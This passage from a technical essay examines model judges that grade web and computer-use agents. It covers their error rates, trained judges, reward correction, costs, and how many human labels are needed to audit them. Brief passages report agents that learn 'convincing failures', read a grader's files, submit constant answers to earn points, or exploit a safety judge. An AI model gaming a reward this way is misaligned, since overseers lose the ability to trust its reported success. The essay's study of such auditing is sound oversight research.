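Looking at one screenshot at a time may also matter less than the written timeline. Wan and colleagues tested parts of the design with stronger models on a difficult set of attempts, measuring F1, which combines precision with the share of successful attempts the judge accepted. F1 fell from 74.9 to 72.6 when they removed the question loop, and to 67.1 when they also removed the descriptions of what changed.

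SeekJudge still makes many mistakes. On AgentRewardBench its precision was 74.2%, so about a quarter of the attempts it accepted were failures.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* splits up the work further. Its Universal Verifier, which runs on GPT-5.2, first turns the task into a list of criteria without seeing the attempt. When a single call wrote and scored the criteria, the model tended to choose ones that suited what the agent had done. The verifier then rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and examines only the most relevant ones.

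The judge scores the criteria once from the record of actions and again with the screenshots, which helps catch claims that the screenshots don't support. A separate pass looks for side effects, such as an extra item in the shopping basket. The final result has two parts, one for how well the agent worked and one for whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that does everything right but is blocked by a login page can get full marks on the first part and fail the second.

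The test used two sets of attempts by Fara-7B, a web agent with 7 billion parameters, and compared the verdicts with human ones:

| Judge | Failures accepted (140 attempts / 106 attempts) | Successes rejected (140 / 106) |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager judge with GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| Universal Verifier with GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

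The first row is essentially the judge OpenWebVoyager used, although it can't have accepted nearly as many failures there. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 reduced wrong acceptances a lot, and the Universal Verifier's design reduced them further.

The 1% figure is probably too favourable, because the designer had refined the verifier on those 140 attempts over 32 experiments. The 8% from the other set is a fairer estimate. Only about one in six attempts in that set succeeded, so the precision implied by the published F1 is only about 61%, compared with 22% for the GPT-4o judge.

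The designer took three weeks to build the verifier. An AI research agent given the same principles took a day to reach about 70% of the verifier's agreement with people, but it made mostly small changes and missed the biggest structural improvements.

### Judges trained for the job

These designs use several model calls for each verdict. Another approach is to train a small model to judge well in one call. Sun and colleagues trained OS-Shepherd this way, starting from Qwen3.5-9B. They had several strong judges review a large collection of attempts and kept an attempt only if the verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges disagreed. About 85% of the attempts passed, which produced roughly 97,000 training examples, each with a judge's written reasoning.

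Agreement among verdicts is more useful here than in a vote, because a training set can leave out disputed cases, while a vote has to decide them all. After the small model had learned to imitate the verdicts, Sun and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning on false successes that it caught only some of the time.

| Test | Model | Successes accepted | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
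| OSReward, full set | Before training | 98.9% | 59.9% |
| OSReward, full set | OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| OSReward, hard subset | Before training | 97.7% | 14.1% |
| OSReward, hard subset | OS-Shepherd-9B | 66.3% | 57.6% |

By these figures, precision on the full set rose from about 65% to 82%. A version with 35 billion parameters did only slightly better on the hard cases and no better overall, so training seems to matter more than size.

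OS-Shepherd still accepts 42% of the hard failures, perhaps partly because of its training data. If all the strong judges accept a failed attempt, it goes into the training set as a success, and the small model learns to accept it too. The filter also removes the cases the strong judges disagree about, which are often the most instructive.

In *SEAgent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a judge and then used it to train an agent. (This is not the Sun behind OSReward.) Their judge, built on Qwen2.5-VL, reads the whole trajectory and marks which steps were useful and which were wrong or redundant. They also trained it to describe how the screen changes, which improved its verdicts. On AgentRewardBench, its precision was 7.5 points higher than the base model's.

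Training rewards the agent for choosing actions similar to the approved ones, such as a click close to the same spot. It also pushes the agent away from steps the judge marked as wrong, but gives those steps only a fifth of the weight. On five OSWorld programs, the agent's success rate rose from 11.3% to 34.5%.

Sun and colleagues reached that result by first training a separate specialist agent for each program, then having one agent imitate all five specialists and continue training. Training one agent on all five programs from the start gave 30.6%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the specialists. The system also writes increasingly difficult tasks, so the gain can't all be attributed to the judge. But the result shows that step verdicts can be part of a successful training loop, whereas in PAE they made the agent worse.

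Step verdicts can also filter poor steps out of attempts that really did succeed. OpenWebVoyager's agent learned from every step of an accepted attempt, including a needless return to Google. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one judge to check whether each step makes sense as part of a plan and another to check whether the agent carried it out correctly. The agent trains only on steps that pass, whether the attempt succeeded or failed. Earlier mistakes stay in its input, so it can learn to recover from them without learning to make them.

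These two judges agreed with people 88.7% and 90.6% of the time, about as often as the judge of whole attempts (90%). They are less likely to help with a false success in which every step looks reasonable until the agent claims to be finished.

### Correcting for known error rates

A different idea is to keep the imperfect judge and adjust the rewards. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, derive the adjustment from two error rates. Let

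- r be the true result of an attempt, 1 for success and 0 for failure;
- v be the judge's verdict, also 1 or 0;
- f be the share of failures that the judge accepts;
- m be the share of successes that it misses.

A successful attempt gets a verdict of 1 with probability 1 − m, and a failed one with probability f. The average verdict for a given true result is therefore

E[v | r] = f + (1 − f − m)·r

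Solving for r and putting the actual verdict in place of the average gives the corrected reward:

corrected reward = (v − f) / (1 − f − m)

Suppose the judge accepts 10% of failures (f) and rejects 20% of successes (m). An accepted attempt then gets a reward of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14. Successes average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and failures average 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. So on average the corrected rewards match a perfect judge's.

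Sumyk and Kosovan trained UI-TARS on verdicts from Qwen2-VL-7B, which saw only the task and the final screenshot. They used human labels on a separate third of their tasks to estimate the judge's error rates.

| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| One agent for all systems, raw verdicts | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| One agent for all systems, corrected | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
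| One agent per system, raw verdicts | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| One agent per system, corrected | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

On OSWorld, the correction raised the score from 28.3% to 43.2% at best, but raw verdicts alone reached 41.8%. The paper's conclusion that raw verdicts slightly hurt performance on OSWorld contradicts its table. The correction added an average of 5.1 points over raw verdicts when each operating system had its own agent, but only 1.6 when one agent handled all three. The paper gives one score per setup and doesn't report how much scores vary between repeated runs.

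The raw verdicts worked even though the judge was very poor. On the Linux tasks used to estimate its errors, it accepted about 25% of failures (f) and missed 52% of successes (m). Its Youden's index, 1 − f − m, was about 0.23, and the theory for random errors requires only that this index be positive.

**When errors depend on the attempt.** The correction assumes that every failure has the same chance of acceptance. In the earlier example of repeated filtering, the judge accepted 95% of true successes, 99% of convincing failures and 5% of plain failures. At the start, its average f was 10.2% and m was 5%. The corrected rewards then average

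- 1.00 for true successes;
- 1.05 for convincing failures;
- −0.06 for plain failures.

The correction gives failures an average reward of zero, as intended. But a convincing failure still gets a higher reward than a real success, so training still pushes the agent towards it. The measured error rates also go out of date. In the same example, the judge accepted 95% of the agent's failures after two rounds, so an f of 10.2% measured at the start would be badly wrong. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that error rates may vary with the task and change as the agent improves, and they suggest estimating them separately for each kind of task.

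Even when the judge's errors are random, rescaling its verdicts to correct for them only multiplies every verdict by one constant and subtracts another. Both constants cancel out in reinforcement learning that scores each attempt relative to its group. ZeroGUI and OpenWebRL use this kind of scoring, so the correction would have no effect on them. In filtered imitation, it would give all accepted attempts the same new weight, which only changes the size of the training step.

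Separate error rates for each kind of task wouldn't change this, because all the attempts in a group are at the same task. The correction would have to treat two accepted attempts at that task differently to favour a real success over a convincing failure. That requires knowing which attempt is more likely to have failed, which the judge got wrong when it accepted both.

Rescaling can't recover lost information either. Rad and colleagues show that, after group scoring, successes score (1 − f − m)/σ higher than failures on average, where σ is the standard deviation of the verdicts. This difference is 2 with a perfect judge and an agent that succeeds half the time, but about 0.47 with the Linux error rates. Rescaling multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same amount, so the difference doesn't change.

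Sumyk and Kosovan used PPO, another form of reinforcement learning. They note that rescaling the rewards makes no difference on average but can affect how stable the training is. The correction also gives rejected attempts a negative reward. If rewards shrink with the length of an attempt, this penalises a quick failure more than a slow one, which might discourage the agent from giving up or answering too early.

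But more accurate rewards don't easily explain their results. The correction helped most when each system had its own agent, where it amounts to a single rescaling. It helped much less with one agent for all systems, where it could at least have adjusted for the judge being less reliable on some of them. The larger gain may have come from a better step size or from luck.

### What a reliable verdict costs

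Sun and colleagues estimate the cost of a modest reinforcement learning run with 200 updates, 16 tasks per update and 16 attempts per task, which requires 51,200 verdicts. The last column applies the same prices to the roughly 5,700 attempts in OpenWebVoyager's three rounds.

| Judge | 51,200 verdicts | One verdict | OpenWebVoyager's three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about $4,000 | 7.8 cents | about $450 |
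| GPT-5.5 | about $2,300 | 4.5 cents | about $260 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | about $68 | 0.13 cents | about $8 |

These price differences add up quickly with reinforcement learning because a project usually needs many training runs. Querying the judge four times, as ZeroGUI does, would roughly quadruple the cost. But a small loop of filtered imitation needs so few verdicts that price is hardly a reason to choose a weak judge. A team repeating OpenWebVoyager today could use GPT-5.5, which accepted far fewer failed attempts than GPT-4o in OSReward, for about $260.

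Judging also takes time. When SeekJudge waited for each attempt to end, each round of interaction took 58.5 seconds. Of these, 18.3 were spent outside the agent and its environment, mostly waiting for verdicts. Wan and colleagues had the judge start on the early steps while the agent was still working, which cut the round to 48.8 seconds and the time outside the agent and its environment to 7.9.

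A strict judge also forces the agent to make more attempts. If a judge rejects 31% of real successes, as the Universal Verifier did on the outside test set, the agent needs about 45% more attempts to collect the same number of successes. OpenWebVoyager's first round would have taken about 100 hours if attempts ran one at a time, so a judge that strict could add as many as 45 hours.

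## What do people still have to do?

People still write many of the tasks, decide what the agent may do on a website, and label the examples used to test whether a judge is reliable, though they no longer have to judge every attempt. Someone should also check whether the judge is still reliable after each round of training, which OpenWebVoyager did not do.

### Human work in OpenWebVoyager

He and colleagues began with 1,516 tasks, and 1,216 of them (80%) came from people:

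- 516 came from the training part of Mind2Web.
- 460 came from users, whose queries another research project had gathered.
- He and colleagues wrote 240 themselves, five for each of the 48 websites.

People wrote 240 of the tasks by hand, and a model generated the other 300. The handwritten tasks are deliberately easy, and a person can complete each in two to six steps. They may have been disproportionately important, because the training loop can't start until the agent succeeds at something.

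From then on, a model wrote all the practice tasks, 1,440 over three rounds. But it imitated earlier tasks, so people's initial choices still influenced what the agent practised.

People also chose the websites and set limits on the tasks. The tasks are mostly searches for information, and none involves a real booking, a payment, a password or personal details. He et al. removed a few tasks because of sensitive advertising or news content. While the agent browsed, people and GPT-4 watched for content violations and found none.

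These limits prevented some mistakes that a judge would otherwise have had to catch. An agent without an account or a credit card can't buy the wrong thing, so a judge that overlooks unwanted purchases does little harm. The clean record is therefore weak evidence of how the same loop would behave with access to someone's accounts.

### The labels behind the judge

Most of the human work has moved from judging the agent's attempts to building and testing judges.

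| Project | What people supplied | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | About 20 trajectories with detailed scores | Tuning the judge's criteria |
| SeekJudge | 10,905 task descriptions | Training the judge |
| SeekJudge | Verdicts on 278 trajectories and 5,634 steps | Testing judges |
| Noise-corrected reward | Success labels for a third of 7,560 tasks | Estimating the judge's error rates |
| OSReward | Verdicts on 1,019 trajectories, about 800 hours | Testing judges |
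| Universal Verifier | Three weeks of an expert's work | Designing the judge |

SeekJudge depended on more human work than the 20 trajectories behind it suggest. Wan and colleagues took all of its training tasks from collections that people had written, and they adjusted its scores for reinforcement learning using OSWorld's handwritten, rule-based checks.

The 800 hours for OSReward come to about 47 minutes per trajectory. At least three people read each one, so a single reading took at most 16 minutes on average. Sun and colleagues count only labelling in the 800 hours. Annotators also wrote about 1,500 candidate tasks, and others screened them and kept about 800.

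Models can take over part of this work. When Wan and colleagues built their test set, one annotator checked every label twice. OpenAI's Codex agent then flagged 51 labels as suspicious. Two people reviewed these, corrected 12 and discarded 7 they couldn't settle. Codex found errors the annotator had missed twice, but it couldn't flag errors it would have made itself.

The work of designing a judge divides up in a similar way. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* reports that the automated researcher fell short of the Universal Verifier when it started from nothing, but beat the expert's best version when it started from that version. The expert found the main ideas, and the automated researcher was better at refining the design. Both needed human labels to measure their progress.

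### How far do ten labels go?

*Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an expert could add by grading only ten tasks in each setting. Its system, Selfsuite, uses GPT-5.5 as an agent for airline, retail and telecom customer service, and for operating apps by writing code.

First, GPT-5.5 reads the public rules of the setting and writes its own judges, usually one to three. If the judges reject an attempt, the agent gets feedback and tries once more. The system keeps the second attempt only if it passes or scores clearly higher than the first.

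Asgari and colleagues took the ten verdicts from the benchmark's own scoring instead of employing a real expert. They used six to look for a better way of combining the judges and the other four to decide whether to adopt it.

| Agent | Success rate (five repeats of 50 tasks) |
|---|---|
| Plain agent | 76.4% |
| Selfsuite without labels | 82.4% |
| Selfsuite with ten labels per setting | 84.4% |

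The labels seem to add two points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 3.8), or five more tasks out of 250. Four of those five were app tasks, but the labels changed the judges only in retail. For the app tasks, the original judges already agreed with all four of the deciding labels.

So the labels may have contributed even less than two points. Also, the version without labels used newly written judges for every repeat, while the version with labels kept the same judges throughout.

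Asgari and colleagues also tried putting the graded attempts into the memory of a different agent system. This added 2.8 points, but the interval runs from −4.6 to 10.2, so the effect could be zero.

Four labels are too few to tell much about a judge's accuracy, because a judge that is right only half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of agreeing with all four.

Selfsuite also never trains the agent. It changes only the agent's notes and whether the agent gets to retry, not the model's weights. If the judges wrongly accept an attempt, the agent misses a retry and may store a bad note, but it doesn't learn to repeat the failure as a trained agent does. So the experiment can't show how many labels a training loop needs.

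### A robot that practised for six hours

If a robot drops a cube, a person may have to put it back before the next attempt, whereas a browser can simply reload a page. *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes FIND, a system designed to reduce the time people spend tidying up between attempts. Its robot arm has eight tasks in four pairs, and the two tasks in each pair undo each other, such as opening and closing a drawer, so one attempt can start where the last one ended.

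Before each attempt, GPT-5.6 Terra identifies which tasks are possible with what is on the table. The system favours tasks the robot has recently failed. Afterwards, the same model compares pictures from before and after the attempt to judge whether it succeeded. The robot's main model stays fixed, while reinforcement learning trains a smaller model that corrects the robot's movements.

In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts and people stepped in 30 times, or once every 12 minutes on average. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. People stepped in 21 times because an object had landed in an awkward position, seven times because objects were hard to separate, and twice because an object was out of reach. They moved objects but didn't correct any verdicts.

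People judged separate test attempts and found that the success rate, averaged over five runs, rose from 55% to 71.9%. The final rate was 70.4% by the model's verdicts on practice attempts, so there is little sign that its verdicts drifted from human judgment. The verdicts were also unusually easy to make, since a photograph shows whether the cube is in the bowl. GPT-5.6 Terra matched human labels on all 100 pairs of test pictures, which a judge that was wrong 3% of the time would do only about one time in 20.

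Nobody labelled rewards during the practice, as Fang and colleagues say, but people did a lot of other work. They recorded 50 demonstrations of each task, 400 in total, listed the tasks, and defined when each is possible. They also labelled 100 scenes and 100 pairs of pictures to choose the model. To measure progress, they judged 160 test attempts per run at every checkpoint. Over five runs, that is 800 attempts per checkpoint, more than the robot made in its six hours of practice.

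### Should people be removed from the loop?

He and colleagues present less human involvement as an advantage because it lets the loop keep expanding. Sun and colleagues argue that people can't label attempts as fast as agents now produce them. At three minutes each, the 43,200 verdicts in a typical OpenWebRL run would take one person 2,160 hours, more than a working year. If training depends on people reading every attempt, more computing power soon stops helping.

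Human verdicts aren't automatically a better training signal than a model's, because people also make mistakes and models are getting better at judging. The expert who judged Wan and colleagues' difficult trajectories, for example, made mistakes.

The main reason to keep people involved is to catch problems that the judge isn't looking for. Suppose an agent buys the right laptop but also adds a warranty nobody wanted. A judge that only checks whether the agent bought the laptop will accept the attempt, and filtered imitation will teach the agent both actions. In AgentRewardBench, human experts marked such side effects, and the judges were very bad at finding them.

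*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* explains why a better list of criteria doesn't solve this. A list written before the attempt can't include every way the attempt might go wrong, so the Universal Verifier searches for side effects separately afterwards. A model can evidently do this search once someone tells it to. But the verifier's designers got their principles from long experience of reading agents' logs, and without it they might not have known what to search for.

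People may also be better at choosing what to work on. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, had Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 build sets of test tasks for AI research agents, with varying amounts of human direction. Muse Spark itself and a smaller model attempted the tasks to show how hard they were, and model judges rejected broken or pointless ones. Claude Opus 5, which took no part in building the tasks, got these scores:

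| Human direction | Claude Opus 5's score |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0 |
| One sentence on what to test | 83.1 |
| Detailed instructions and chosen sources | 65.9 |

The second and third rows are both for tasks about whether a reply to a peer reviewer answers the criticism, so the topic can't explain the difference between one sentence and detailed instructions. On a second topic, the scores were 90.7 and 84.4, a smaller difference in the same direction. The first row isn't directly comparable because Muse Spark, given no direction, chose its own topic. That topic also came from a single run. Tasks made without human direction failed the validity checks more often.

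Li and colleagues expect this to change as models improve. Their evidence also applies only indirectly to web agents, because training requires tasks that the agent sometimes solves, rather than the hardest possible ones.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because the argument about scale applies only to having people read *every* attempt. People can estimate how often the judge is wrong by reading a sample, and the sample size they need hardly grows with the number of attempts.

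### How many attempts would a person have to check?

Suppose that after each round, a person reads a random sample of the accepted attempts to estimate the judge's precision. The number to read is

n = z²·p·(1 − p) / e²

where

- z is 1.96 for 95% confidence;
- p is the precision;
- e is the margin of error, here 0.05 for five percentage points.

In the worst case, a precision of 50%, the person has to read 385 attempts. At 80% precision, 246 are enough, and at 90%, 139 are enough.

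Every round of OpenWebVoyager had fewer than 385 accepted attempts. In a smaller group, each attempt a person reads is a larger share of the total, so they need to read only n / (1 + (n − 1)/N) attempts, where n is 385 and N is the number accepted.

| Round | Accepted | To check for a five-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 110 |
| 2 | 205 | 134 |
| 3 | 207 | 135 |

The sample covers 379 of the 564 accepted attempts. In a loop this small, people could have labelled every accepted attempt. The attempts were short, about six steps each, so if one took five minutes to check, the sample would take about 32 hours and all 564 would take 47. Checking them all could have removed most of the false successes before training, and GPT-4o would still have saved people from reading more than 5,000 rejected attempts.

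**Rejected attempts matter too.** Precision doesn't show how many successes the judge missed. To find the agent's true success rate, a person has to sample both groups and combine them:

s = a·p + (1 − a)·r

Here, s is the true success rate, a is the acceptance rate, p is the precision and r is the share of rejected attempts that actually succeeded.

In OpenWebVoyager's first round, GPT-4o accepted 152 attempts and rejected about 1,855. Suppose 75% of the accepted attempts and 2% of the rejected ones were really successes. There would then be 114 successes among the accepted attempts and about 37 among the rejected ones, or about 151 in total. The acceptance rate would almost exactly match the true success rate, even though a quarter of the accepted attempts were failures and GPT-4o had missed about a quarter of the successes.

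A person who read only the accepted attempts would find failures that the judge wrongly accepted, but not successes that it wrongly rejected. If the judge keeps rejecting one kind of success, such as a correct report that no hotel meets the conditions, the agent never learns to produce it.

Missed successes are harder to measure because they are rare and scattered through the much larger group of rejected attempts. If a person read 385 of those attempts and found that 2% were successes, the whole group could still contain anywhere from roughly 15 to 60 successes.

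*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem by estimating the judge's error rates from human labels and using them to correct its acceptance rate. This also requires examples of both real successes and real failures. The paper recommends labelling about ten of each first, then adding more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty.

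In one of their examples, about 200 labels are enough for an interval narrower than ten points, but that example is unusually favourable. The judge accepts 30% of all attempts and 30% of failures, so the estimated success rate is zero, and the half of the interval below zero is dropped because a success rate can't be negative. If the same judge accepted 50% of attempts, their formula would require about 880 labels with an equal split, or about 700 with the best split.

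**The labels also go out of date.** The correction used by Lee and colleagues still works if the agent succeeds more often, but it assumes the judge's error rates stay the same. Those rates may change during training because the agent's failures change. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a mismatch between the labelled examples and the new ones can bias the result without showing up in its own diagnostic tests. A person therefore has to label new attempts in every round.

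Even then, small changes between rounds are hard to detect. If each round's estimate has a margin of error of five points, the difference between two rounds has a margin of about seven.

**Deciding whether to stop training takes fewer labels than estimating precision accurately.** Suppose a person reads 50 accepted attempts per round and stops training if at least 15 are failures. If the precision is 85%, they would stop by mistake about once in 200 rounds. If it has fallen to 55%, they would catch the drop about 99% of the time. But a sample of 50 can easily miss rare problems. If 1% of accepted attempts have a harmful side effect, a sample of 50 has a 39% chance of including one, compared with 98% for a sample of 385. To catch it, the person has to look for side effects as well as check whether the agent did the task.

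### Checks that developers already use

Some recent training projects include regular checks, though not for web agents trained by filtered imitation. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes audits of 10,000 to 100,000 sessions each, run every one to three days during reinforcement learning in 147 environments. The developers searched the records for suspicious signs, such as an agent reading the grader's files or many sessions getting exactly the same score, which usually means that a constant answer earns points. They also reconstructed the work from the three best sessions in each environment and checked what it really did.

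That comes to at most 441 sessions per audit, which is feasible even for very large runs. Checking the highest-scoring sessions is a good way to find cheating, but measuring what share of all rewarded sessions are false successes requires a random sample, or one with known proportions.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) has something closer to a stopping rule. It concerns judges that decide whether a language model's response is safe. Its developers fix the judge's questions before training and compare its verdicts with those of other judges during training. If the comparison clearly shows that the model is exploiting the judge, they have to change the judge or the form of the reward. Because the first reference judge might share the training judge's blind spots, a warning from a second one leads to a human audit.

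In the audit, two people label 200 responses, some accepted and some rejected, from the last 50 training steps. According to the paper, this shows how common the judge's confident mistakes are at the end of training, but not whether they have become more common. Detecting an increase would also require the same audit at the start.

In *WeaveBench* (2026), a test for computer-using agents, one of the researchers spot-checked every verdict from the GPT-5.5 judge, which is practical for a test but not for training. *SearchArt* (2026) instead uses an automated auditor to look for unreliable verdicts. This saves time, but the auditor may miss the same things as the judge.

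*Agent Gym* (2026) describes an agent that learns written rules, each of which an expert must approve before it takes effect. The software enforces this step, so the model can't skip it. Nobody can read a change to billions of weights the way an expert reads a new rule. In filtered imitation, the closest equivalent is to read the accepted attempts before training on them.

Human checks could also improve the training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows mathematically that training on a judge's verdicts alone can't reduce false successes without also losing some correct responses. If someone supplies the true result for some of the accepted responses, and this correction is strong enough to outweigh the judge's errors, training can make false successes less likely and correct responses more likely. A loop like OpenWebVoyager's could use a simple version of this by removing the false successes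 that people find, along with any other accepted attempts that contain the same mistake.
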